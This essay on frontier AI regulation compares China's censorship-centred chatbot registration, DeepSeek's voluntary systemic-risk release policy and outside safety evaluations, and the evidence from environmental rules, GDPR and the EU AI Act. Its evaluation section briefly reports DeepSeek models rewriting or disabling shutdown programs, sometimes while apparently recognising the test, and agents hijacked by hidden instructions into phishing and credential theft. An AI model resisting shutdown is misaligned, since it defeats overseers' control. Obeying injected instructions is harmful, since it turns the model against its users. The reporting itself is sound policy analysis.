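Chinese training data could explain some of this, since decades of censorship have removed much from the Chinese internet. But each model behaved fairly similarly in Chinese and English, while Chinese and American models differed much more from each other. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were not just worse in general. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the Interim Measures, refused least. All this points towards regulation,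 although Pan and Xu say their study can't prove the cause.

Political refusals are a defect for historians and journalists but matter much less to a company that wants help with software. Pan and Xu did not measure performance in mathematics or programming. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored as well as GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics and far below it on hacking, a pattern that political censorship would not explain. Filtering could still remove useful training data along with the forbidden material. To measure that loss, a developer would have to train the same large model with and without the filter, and no one has published such a test.

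### Political content and catastrophic risk

Chinese law strictly regulates different dangers from those American and European safety mandates address. Levy and Perl (2026) point out in *Bounding the Black Box* that Chinese rules sort AI systems mainly by their capacity to shape political discourse. Regulators therefore watch a popular chatbot with modest abilities closely but ignore a far more capable model used only inside a company.

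| | China | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm targeted | Political and other forbidden content | Mass casualties or very large financial damage | Systemic risk from highly capable general-purpose models |
| What triggers the main duties | Offering a service that could influence the mainland public | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Selling or publishing a model in the EU, with a presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations |
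| Stage | Training data, first launch and operation | Mostly release, with some duties for internal use | Development, release and operation |
| Who approves a launch | The CAC | No one | No one, but the Commission can later restrict or withdraw a model |
| Likely cost | Months before a first launch, at least in 2023 and 2024 | Well under 1 percent of a large research budget | More than in America, because testing is compulsory |

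None of the 31 risks in the Chinese standard is about AI-aided cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of human control. Instructions for making a nerve agent would probably count as content that endangers national security, so a chatbot should refuse to give them. But the testers look at what the chatbot says in ordinary use. A test for catastrophic risk mainly has to establish whether the underlying model contains the information needed to make the nerve agent and whether a determined user could extract it, and the testers don't have to check either.

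Some Chinese duties help with both kinds of danger. Developers must check their models for backdoors, watch for users trying to manipulate the models, and keep the computers that train a model separate from those that serve customers. Several Chinese developers have also adopted voluntary safeguards against catastrophic risks. Still, most of what a Chinese company spends on registration pays for censorship and provides very little protection against a disaster.

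The CAC already has access to public chatbots before launch, a staff with years of experience and the power to keep a chatbot offline. The government could therefore add questions about weapons and hacking to the existing tests much faster than the United States could create an approval system from nothing. The life-cycle standards planned in November 2026 may go in this direction. According to AiSeek, reports describe them as one of the most comprehensive efforts to deal with AI that escapes human control. The government has not yet published them, so it is unclear whether they will bind developers or cover models that are not on sale.

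### Sheehan's argument

Sheehan cites China's record to dispute the claim that regulation would make America lose the AI race. He argues that for about four years China has had the most extensive and burdensome AI regulations in the world, with more than half a dozen binding national rules. When the Interim Measures took effect in 2023, the best Chinese models were far behind and seemed likely to fall further back, but Chinese developers have since largely caught up.

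Sheehan thinks talent, capital and computing power matter far more than regulation, and China has plenty of researchers and large technology companies. He doesn't claim that regulation itself helped Chinese developers, but he gives some credit to the way China regulates, which officials call "small, fast, flexible". The government issues narrow rules quickly, reuses tools such as the registry and leaves many details to technical standards. In 2022 regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms, but years of meetings with companies have made them more competent and their enforcement more reasonable.

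The argument works well against the strong claim that any serious regulation before release is fatal to developers. A Chinese company has to satisfy officials before it can launch, while an American one only has to publish some documents. If DeepSeek and Moonshot could succeed under the Chinese rules, it is hard to believe that SB 53 will ruin Anthropic or OpenAI.

Chinese developers might have caught up faster without the rules. If the best Chinese model is five months behind today, the rules may have added nothing to that gap, or they may have added two months, in which case the model would otherwise be only three months behind. The record fits both possibilities equally well, because no one can observe how Chinese developers would have done without the rules.

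China's experience is also a poor guide to the most burdensome American proposals. Registration delays a public launch, but Chinese researchers can use the new model in the meantime. A 90-day ban on internal use, of the kind Amodei has suggested, would interfere with research directly, and China has never tried anything like it. Chinese registration is more comparable to the voluntary 30-day government test before release in Trump's order of June 2026, though that test is much milder than what the CAC demands.

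China was also behind for the whole period. A company waiting for approval in 2023 could spend the time studying what OpenAI had done. The leader has nobody to copy, so a delay of the same length may weaken its position more. The comparison would be fairer if China had been ahead when it introduced its rules and had stayed ahead.

### Flexible enforcement and state support

Another reading of this history is that the burden on Chinese companies was never as heavy as the rules suggest. Wooster writes that China's state-backed companies face "no comparable burden at home". This is wrong as a description of Chinese law, which requires a censor's approval to launch a chatbot, while American law does not. The claim is more plausible if it refers to the burden left after lenient enforcement and government help.

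A good deal of evidence suggests that the Chinese government is lenient with AI developers. The government softened the 2023 draft after companies complained. Alibaba's cloud company, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax all helped to draft the national standard that their own chatbots have to meet. In its introduction to the translation of the standard, CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts, given the cutthroat competition among Chinese developers. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to simplify registration and reduce its cost. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told the New York Times that China doesn't want strict laws to weaken companies' incentives to innovate.

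The Chinese state also helps its AI companies in ways that a safety law doesn't help American developers. Government funds invest in AI, and local governments and state-owned companies have rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models. Censorship keeps competitors out, because foreign chatbots have to follow the same content rules and the government can block those that don't. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. Baidu had to wait five and a half months before it could open ERNIE Bot to everyone, but its Chinese customers did not leave for OpenAI in that time.

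State attention also creates problems for Chinese developers. After R1 made DeepSeek famous, the authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening its investors, and some employees had to hand in their passports, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Venture capital investment in Chinese AI startups fell by almost half in the year to the first quarter of 2025, which Carnegie attributes partly to regulatory scrutiny, along with slow growth and political tension. A company that can't raise money may lose more than one that waits three months for the CAC's approval, and approval times don't measure that loss.

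So Sheehan's comparison probably overstates the net burden on Chinese developers, and Wooster certainly understates it. If state help made the rules bearable, American developers could bear similar costs more easily in one respect, because they have far more private capital. But they would not get a protected home market in return, and a Chinese competitor could sell to their customers while they waited.

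The burden in China may also grow. The Carnegie Endowment describes a cycle in which the government loosens its rules when it feels behind and tightens them when it feels strong. That cycle suggests tighter rules now that Chinese companies are close to the frontier, but the weak economy is a reason to keep them loose. If the planned law and standards extend to training and internal use, they will provide evidence of how regulation affects research that registration has not.

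## Chinese developers' safeguards against catastrophic risks

The tests for registering a chatbot in China mostly look for forbidden content, so a Chinese developer that checks whether its model could help someone build a weapon does so largely by choice. Some now run such checks. In late 2026 DeepSeek published a policy on catastrophic risks and commissioned an outside group to test one of its models, while Z.ai and Alibaba took smaller steps. Chinese developers still seem to do less safety work than the leading American companies, which probably saves them about a month per release and fairly little money.

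### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk" on its website. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. As 刘 explains, it distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do, so a model that can deceive people but does not tend to is a different case from one that does tend to. DeepSeek also checks whether its safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

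DeepSeek assesses its online services and its downloadable weights separately, and ChinaTechNews reports that approval for one does not carry over to the other. Downloaded weights come without the safety filters of DeepSeek's own service, so for every model it plans to release openly, the company promises to run tests without those filters in all four risk areas.

DeepSeek uses tests to place the model in one of three tiers. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), it decides the tier separately for each risk area, regardless of the model's overall rank.

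| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analyse the risk against "red lines", apply safeguards, consider a phased release and get an ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Show a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, record it internally and get the committee's approval |

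A model that matched the best closed model at hacking would be in L3 for cyberattacks even if it were mediocre at most other things, and DeepSeek would have to keep its weights private unless it could show the margin. If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技 (2026).

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that outside experts may join when necessary. DeepSeek promises to keep the people who evaluate models independent of the people who release them. But the committee relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and the company doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the margin.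 The documentation for each new model only has to confirm the assessment, summarise the results and give the reasons for release.

American developers also choose their own thresholds, but California can sue large developers that break their plans, while DeepSeek's policy is voluntary.

The tiers themselves have a weakness, because they rate a model against its competitors rather than against a fixed level of danger. This makes some sense, since a model adds little risk if attackers can already download one that is better at hacking. But if Moonshot released a much more dangerous model next year, DeepSeek could then treat a slightly weaker one as L1, even if the same model would be L3 today.

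The policy would also have changed little so far. An outside evaluation in November found that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, released in August, was less capable than the best open-weight models in every risk area tested. That would put it in L1, so DeepSeek could have released the weights after an ordinary assessment. The strictest rule will apply only once DeepSeek reaches the frontier in a dangerous area, and Chinese models have tended to lag furthest in hacking. Even then, keeping the weights private would have some commercial benefit, because a company can charge more for a model that nobody else can host.

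### The missing document

The Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* that the summary was gone from DeepSeek's site a day after the company published it. The article relies on copies that users had saved. ChinaTechNews described the policy as current on 5 December and did not mention a removal, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek has withdrawn the policy, is revising it or has only moved the file.

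The removal of the December document is weak evidence that DeepSeek changed its mind. The company also took down an August note about the improved abilities of V4 Pro 0813 soon after posting it, according to it-daily's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, but it did not withdraw the model. DeepSeek may also have had reason to reword the December document, because some developers had taken it as a sign that the company would stop releasing weights, although it opens with a promise to continue. Still, the document's safety promise deserves less trust now that it has disappeared overnight without a clear explanation.

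### Whether foreign law prompted the policy

If European law prompted DeepSeek's policy, the EU AI Act already places some safety burden on a Chinese developer, which would weaken the claim that such laws burden only Western companies. Circumstantial evidence suggests that the law may have prompted it. The policy uses the Act's term "systemic risk", and the four risks it names are almost the same as those in the European code of practice. DeepSeek's weights are available in Europe, and the policy appeared four months after the Commission gained the power to fine developers.

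A developer can follow European ideas without any legal pressure. METR (2025) published a sample safety framework, drawn mainly from the European code, that anyone may copy. DeepSeek has not signed the code. ChinaTechNews mentions the AI Act only as a law that may require European users of DeepSeek's weights to run their own tests.

DeepSeek also had domestic reasons to publish a safety policy. In September 2026 TC260, a Chinese standards committee under the internet regulator, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). It warns that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether the technology will exceed human foresight and control. DeepSeek published its policy less than three months later. The policy takes its red lines from a Chinese framework that covers the same four areas as the European code, so its resemblance to European rules doesn't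 show whether DeepSeek was following the Chinese framework or the European code. European law may have contributed, but nothing published so far shows that it was the cause.

### The Chinese risk framework

The red lines come from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, by the research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI. Under the framework, a developer identifies risks, sets thresholds, analyses and evaluates the risks, reduces them, and assigns responsibility for the whole process. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines give early warning that a model needs stronger safeguards.

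How close a model is to a line depends on what it can do, who might misuse it, and where people use it. Suppose a model can help a trained biologist fix a failed experiment with a dangerous virus. The risk is fairly small if the developer sells access only to known laboratories and monitors what they ask. It is much larger if anyone can download the model, even though the model's ability is the same.

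Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the first version of the framework in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model crossed a red line, and none crossed a yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. These results are from July 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

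Many procedures in version 2.0 assume that the developer can restrict access to a model, monitor its users and withdraw it. None of this works once the weights are public, so Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote a companion for open models in November 2026. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend that developers of open models act at lower levels of dangerous ability, because they can't rely on later controls. They also note that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by training it further on harmless data. At the frontier, they expect misuse to come mostly from well-resourced groups, since running the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and skill.

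The companion leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. That judgment is debatable, because in the same month Concordia AI's own tests found that a DeepSeek model resisted being shut down much more often without guardrails, which is how many people who download the weights will run it. DeepSeek's policy covers loss of control, so it is more cautious than the companion in this respect.

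### Outside tests of DeepSeek's models

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI tested the model with and without guardrails and compared it with its predecessor and with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation and agreed the fee in advance, but had no say in the test design or the conclusions.

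The model was safer than its predecessor, and its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models. The main concerns were that it could help with hacking and with some biological tasks. Its safeguards weakened considerably when testers tried to get round them, though guardrails helped a good deal. Without guardrails, the model rewrote the program meant to shut it down in a large minority of the relevant tests. Concordia AI urges caution about that result because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

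DeepSeek deserves credit for paying for a public report that includes embarrassing results. 范 (2026) notes in *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* that the companies commissioning such audits had mostly been American. But Concordia AI published its findings more than three months after DeepSeek released the model, so the evaluation can't have delayed the release, and anyone who wanted the weights could already get them. Concordia AI also worked only through the model's online interface. METR's October review of Anthropic went deeper because METR saw internal evidence that Anthropic would not publish.

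Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 34 evaluations of the newer DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 by another Beijing group, Fangcun AI. The model did better than earlier versions on several tests but sometimes disabled software meant to shut it down. It almost always stopped doing so when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Reuters calls Fangcun's report an unusual public assessment of a domestic model by a Chinese group.

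Two Chinese evaluations in two months suggest that outside testing is becoming more normal in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had reported that more Chinese organisations were doing safety evaluations, but cautioned that the science of measuring these risks was immature in China and elsewhere.

CAISI gave the harshest assessment in September 2025, when it found DeepSeek's models much easier to misuse than American ones. NIST reports that, in a simulated environment, agents hijacked by hidden instructions sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details. One of the four American models in the study, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so openness alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

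The Commerce Department promoted this study as proof that "American AI dominates", so its findings need independent confirmation. Concordia AI's results provide some, since DeepSeek's safeguards still failed under determined attack a year later. But they also suggest that the 2025 findings are out of date, because V4 Pro 0813 with guardrails on was at least as safe as the comparable open models Concordia AI tested. The two groups used different tests, so their results don't show how much of the gap with American models has closed.

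### How other Chinese developers compare

Among the other Chinese developers, Z.ai has come closest to the leading American companies' practice of publishing safety plans and test results, because it helped write the framework for open models. But that framework is general guidance, and helping to write it does not commit Z.ai to hold back any model. Alibaba and Tencent have said they will reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models to make open releases safer, according to 观察者网. This is narrower than a full safety plan, but it could change the models more.

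Moonshot's testing is harder to judge. Its published benchmarks for Kimi K3 left out cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Moonshot may have tested for dangers in these areas without publishing the results, but customers and governments can't rely on tests they don't know about. ByteDance is the hardest to assess because outsiders can use its main models only through its own services, not on their own computers.

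Open weights partly make up for what developers don't disclose, because outsiders can test the models themselves. Concordia AI included GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in its comparison, and the British and American government institutes also tested K3. But tests that start after release require nothing of the developer and can't stop the weights from spreading. They also don't show what the company knew when it decided to publish the weights.

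*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the quality of developers' safety plans in detail, including whether they look for dangers nobody has thought of yet. One plan scored zero on this because it described no procedure for finding new kinds of risk before release. DeepSeek's policy came out a year after the assessment, so the assessment can't show how it compares. But published accounts of the policy describe four fixed risk areas and no such procedure, so DeepSeek might well lose points here too.

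### What the difference saves

Chinese developers can save money and time, or avoid losing performance, by doing less to guard against catastrophic risks. Scott Alexander allowed $25 million a year for an American company's testing. A Chinese company that did no testing would save at most about that much, and probably less, because testers in China would earn lower salaries. Saving $25 million would amount to about 0.2 percent of the $12 billion that DeepSeek was raising in October 2026.

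Alexander's $25 million testing budget would weigh more on a developer that spends less. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, Epoch AI's compute estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking implies a rental cost of about $6 million, a quarter of that budget. But Moonshot also pays for staff and failed experiments, so a single training run is too small a base for the comparison. If the company spent $1 billion a year on research, the $25 million would be 2.5 percent of it, which is noticeable but would not decide the contest.

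The time saved may matter more. If scaling01 is right that more thorough safety testing delays American companies' releases by about a month, Chinese developers that tested as thoroughly would release each model a month later. A public lead of five months would grow to six, but the true lead would stay the same.

Safeguards that change the model could put a developer at a greater disadvantage than testing does. Finding a weakness in a program takes many of the same skills as repairing it, so if Alibaba removes much of a model's hacking ability, the model may also get worse at ordinary software work. Most customers would notice that sooner than they would notice a missing safety report.

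All these figures are based on American costs. A proper estimate would need to use what each Chinese developer spends on safety and how many weeks it holds back a finished model for testing. It should also exclude work on political content, which can occupy the same staff but does little to prevent a catastrophe.

### Convergence or commercial pressure

These developments may show that Chinese safety practices are converging with American and European ones. DeepSeek's policy has much the same structure as American safety plans, with named risks, thresholds, tests and conditions for release. Chinese groups now publish critical evaluations of Chinese models, and an official standards committee has raised the possibility that AI will escape human control. If this continues, American and European mandates will put their developers at less of a disadvantage, because Chinese competitors will be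 doing some of the same work.

A sceptic would say that these promises require little sacrifice from the companies now and may not be kept once they require more. 刘 doubts that companies will keep voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek would also face a problem familiar from the American debate. If it withheld a model's weights while Moonshot published a similar model, it would lose users to Moonshot and the world would be little safer. A Chinese mandate binding both companies would remove that disadvantage, and the safety standards the government promised in November 2026 might eventually do this.

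American developers' promises are also largely voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted expensive delays in autumn 2026. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have given up as much to reduce catastrophic risk. That may be because Chinese developers are less willing, or because their models have not yet been dangerous enough for them to face that choice.

The evidence currently fits the sceptical reading slightly better, since DeepSeek has yet to apply its policy to a model it badly wants to release. The technology site 智东西 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, similarly argues that the real test is whether DeepSeek keeps running the tests without guardrails and how it measures its safety margins. If the documentation for DeepSeek's next major model contains the promised statement on the risk assessment, with results and reasons, the policy is probably still in use, whatever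 happened to the page on the website. A model in L2 or L3 would be a much better test, because DeepSeek would then have to choose between its own conditions and a release its users expect.

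## Evidence from Europe, privacy law and environmental rules

Governments have often regulated an industry before other countries did, and economists have measured the effects. Environmental rules slightly reduced regulated companies' trade and productivity, mostly in a few heavily polluting industries. The EU's privacy law did more harm, chiefly to small and young companies, while Google and Facebook benefited most clearly. Most of Europe's weakness in AI predates the AI Act, though it is often cited as a warning about AI law.

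### Environmental rules and factories that could move

Economists have two competing predictions about a country that regulates pollution first. Under the pollution haven hypothesis, the country's costs rise and polluting production gradually moves to countries with laxer rules. With greenhouse gases, this causes carbon leakage, in which emissions rise abroad as they fall at home. An AI safety mandate that drove customers to untested Chinese models would fail similarly, because the regulating country would lose business and some of the safety benefit.

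The Porter hypothesis, named after the economist Michael Porter, is more favorable to regulation. Its weak version holds that well-designed rules encourage innovation, and its strong version that the innovation often more than offsets the cost of complying.

*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviews studies of what happened after rules took effect, leaving out forecasts. The table gives some of the main results. "Strict" counties are those where federal law imposed tighter rules because the air was dirty.

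| Outcome | Place and period | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | United States, 1977–1986 | With 1% more spending on pollution control, net imports rose 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada |
| Trade | 42 countries, 1996–2011 | A 10% wider gap in energy prices raised imports by 0.2% |
| Location | New York State counties, 1980–1990 | Strict counties attracted nearly 63% fewer relocating plants |
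| Foreign investment | US states, 1977–1994 | With 10% higher relative pollution costs, foreign investment in manufacturing fell 0.79% |
| Jobs | US counties, 1972–1987 | Strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs, 3.4% of US manufacturing employment |
| Productivity | US plants, 1972–1993 | Polluting plants in strict counties became 4.8% less productive, nearly all in the first year |

The 63 percent figure is much larger than the others, probably because a factory that moves to the next county can keep its workers, suppliers and customers. Studies that compared whole states or countries mostly found weaker effects or none. Some of the 590,000 jobs moved to neighboring counties, so the country as a whole lost fewer than that.

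The evidence on carbon leakage is also somewhat reassuring. The EU's carbon market covers about 12,000 sites, and one study estimated that it raised material costs by 5 to 8 percent for power, cement, iron and steel companies. Branger, Quirion and Chevallier looked for a rise in Europe's net imports of cement and steel when carbon prices rose between 2004 and 2012, and found little sign of one. But governments gave heavy industry many of its permits free in those years, so the burden was fairly mild.

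The strong Porter hypothesis has little empirical support. The carbon market increased low-carbon innovation at regulated companies by 30 percent compared with similar unregulated ones, but Dechezleprêtre and Sato found no evidence that such innovation makes companies more competitive overall. Some of this innovation replaces other research. For example, carmakers that did more research on clean engines did correspondingly less on conventional ones.

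Abiri cites this literature to argue that AI rules need not slow innovation, and writes that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". The review supports the claim that the harm is usually small, but not the claim that compliance pays for itself. BYD is also a Chinese company, so the example is unlikely to reassure anyone worried about China.

As a share of turnover, the costs of complying with frontier AI rules are of a similar order to those of environmental rules. American paper, steel and oil-refining plants spent about 1 percent of their turnover on environmental compliance in 2005. For an AI developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the pessimistic estimate of compliance costs is 1.25 percent of turnover, and Scott Alexander's figure for testing is a tenth of that. The air rules lowered factory productivity by 4.8 percent. If a mandate slowed the AI developer's research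 by the same percentage for one year, the developer would lose about two and a half weeks of progress.

High fixed costs also make companies less likely to relocate. Researchers have found it hard to detect pollution havens in industries that need a lot of capital, because a steelworks is expensive to rebuild elsewhere. An AI company with tens of billions of dollars in American data centres would also find it expensive to move. But its customers can switch to a Chinese model in an afternoon, with no equivalent of the transport costs that protected European cement makers from imports.

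A temporary setback could also matter more in AI than in the industries these studies cover. One European study in the review found that the loss of productivity disappeared within two years, and economists reasonably treat such a loss as minor. But the American lead in AI is only about five months, so a two-year setback could last longer than the lead itself. Falling behind in AI could also mean losing a military advantage, whereas a cement maker that falls behind loses some sales.

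### What the privacy law did

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a closer comparison because it regulates software companies. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. It limits how companies collect and use personal data, and it covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU.

Jia, Jin and Wagman measured the GDPR's effect on venture capital, the money investors put into young companies, using deals from January 2014 to April 2019. They subtracted the change in the number of American deals from the change in the number of European deals, so that a worldwide boom or slump would not distort the result. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), European companies made 26.1 percent fewer deals a month than this comparison predicted. The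 fall was 31 percent for companies that relied heavily on data and 34 percent for early-stage deals.

That is a large effect, but the method may exaggerate it. If an investor moved a deal from Berlin to Boston, the comparison would count the move twice, as a European loss and an American gain. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, though money could have moved there as well. The data also end less than a year after enforcement began, and the effect was already weaker in the second six months.

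American investors pulled back the most, leading 20.6 percent fewer European deals, according to Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* The 13 percent fall among European investors was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. A later version of the paper, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues, also compared industries that use a lot of personal data with industries that use little. Deals with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 percent in the data-heavy European industries.

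The law also reduced the supply of apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third disappeared, and the number of new apps fell by about half. The apps that disappeared had a combined market share of only 3.3 percent, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022), so few users will have missed them. The fall in new apps matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will succeed, and the later groups of new apps contained 40 percent fewer hits.

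Other changes at the store in 2018, including any removal of poor apps by Google, could explain part of this. But the researchers also surveyed 650 German developers, and one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law. One in eleven had finished an app and decided not to launch it.

Large American companies gained market share when the EU began enforcing its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside services, such as advertising and visitor statistics, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15 percent fewer of these services for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, and services owned by Google and Facebook gained share. Across all services, these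 changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but they persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

Profits followed a similar pattern. *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) compared companies worldwide by how much they depended on European customers. It found that the law cut technology companies' profits by 2.1 percent but did not reduce their sales. VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally*, which describes an earlier version of the study, reports that small information technology companies lost twice as much as the average company, with no significant effect on giants such as Apple and Google.

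GDPR applied to Google and Facebook, but these foreign companies still gained from it because a large company can spread its legal costs over far more customers than a small one can. None of these studies measured whether Chinese companies gained. They provide good evidence that regulation can favour large companies over small ones, but very little evidence about whether it favours companies it doesn't cover.

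For frontier AI, this suggests that a burdensome mandate would hurt the leading American developers less than their smaller American challengers. California and New York reduce the risk to smaller developers by placing the heaviest duties only on large ones. Losing new entrants may also matter less at the frontier than in apps, because few startups can afford to train a frontier model.

GDPR is harsher than SB 53 in one important respect. It restricted data that many internet companies depended on, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to produce documents. For months, nobody knew exactly what counted as compliance with GDPR. But vague rules can be expensive even before they apply. Investment in European companies that sell to consumers fell significantly after the EU adopted GDPR and before it could fine anyone. Investment could fall in the same way after an AI law is adopted.

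### Why Europe lags in AI

The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* reports that Vice President JD Vance warned the EU at a Paris summit in February 2025 that it was "late to the race" in AI because its digital rules had held back progress. The AI Act is too recent to be the cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, while the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later.

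The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, so investors might have reacted early, as they did with GDPR. That could explain some of the lag between 2021 and 2024, but not the shortage of capital, which is older. Jia and colleagues report that over about a decade, venture investment averaged 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 percent in the United States. Since 2013, American investors have set up 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, and European investors have set up 11. Training a frontier model takes a lot of money before it earns any, so the gap in capital is probably the most important difference.

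Other causes matter too. America has far more AI data centres, and Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, reported in 2024 that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. A European startup must also deal with 27 sets of tax, company and employment law as it grows. But electricity prices and differing national laws probably matter less for AI models than for other industries, because a developer in Paris can rent computers in Texas and its chatbot can answer in any European language.

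Britain left the EU before the Commission proposed the AI Act and had no comparable law while American developers pulled ahead, yet it still has no independent company at the frontier. Its best candidate, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014. This suggests that the AI Act did not cause Europe's lag, but Britain kept GDPR, so the comparison doesn't rule out other European digital law as a cause.

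Bradford (2024) argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* that strict digital regulation is not the main reason for Europe's weakness in technology. Bradford attributes it instead to American companies having better opportunities to grow, deeper capital markets, more forgiving bankruptcy law, more open immigration and more flexible labour markets.

Critics think this view is too kind to the regulators. Sánchez de la Cruz (2025), in *Europe's TechReg Paradox*, argues that Europe has fallen behind largely because of overregulation, and counts nearly 100 EU technology laws in ten years. Jamison (2025), in *Europe's Tech Strategy*, notes that 20 of the world's 25 most valuable companies are American and only one, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, is from the EU. This ranking shows that Europe is behind, but it doesn't establish the cause.

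The GDPR studies give the critics a much better argument. The privacy law drove away American capital, so regulation caused some of the capital shortage that Bradford treats as a separate cause. That part is probably small, though. Suppose GDPR permanently cut the money invested in European startups by 26.1 percent, the same percentage by which it cut the number of deals. Undoing that would raise venture investment from 0.2 to about 0.27 percent of GDP, closing a seventh of the gap with the United States. Other digital laws may have added to the damage, but nobody has measured the combined effect of all of them.

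Bankruptcy, immigration and employment rules are also regulation, so a critic who blames European regulation in this broad sense partly agrees with Bradford. But repealing the AI Act would not make it easier to dismiss staff, close a failed company or hire an engineer from India. On the evidence so far, Bradford is right about the AI Act and mostly right about digital regulation, though GDPR did more harm than the phrase "false choice" implies.

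### The decision to delay the AI Act

The EU has nevertheless postponed part of the Act, partly for the sake of competitiveness. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament (2026) approved an amended version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, gave final approval on 29 June. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring, were due in August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI built into products, such as medical devices, were due in August 2027 and will now apply from 2 August 2028.

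The official reasons for the delay were partly practical and partly economic. Companies had no agreed technical standards to follow, and some member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the Parliament, adds that these gaps had made compliance more expensive than the EU expected. Draghi's report had also warned that heavy regulation could hurt European companies, and the minister who spoke for the Council called the delay a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

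The Commission estimated that its proposal would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that came from dropping a duty to make sure staff understand AI. Changing the dates for high-risk systems would save between €68 million and €204 million. Even the full sum is less than 0.2 percent of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. The estimate leaves out projects that companies abandoned because they feared the rules, and the Commission did no separate impact assessment that might have counted them.

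Few people were satisfied with the changes. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls them more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only bought itself time. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an industry association, wanted the delay but said that makers of machinery, medical technology and industrial software would still face overlapping requirements. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry considers the wider deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far. An association of small European technology companies, quoted by Niestadt, said that simplification alone would not "reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technologies".

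The delay should not change Europe's position against foreign suppliers much, because the high-risk rules would also have applied to American and Chinese systems sold in Europe. Dechezleprêtre and Sato point out that identical rules give neither competitor an advantage. European companies do benefit somewhat more from the delay, since they tend to make a larger share of their sales in Europe.

The delay also did not change frontier developers' duties or the Commission's power to fine them. It applied to hiring software and medical devices, so the omnibus is not an admission that AI safety law was holding Europe back.

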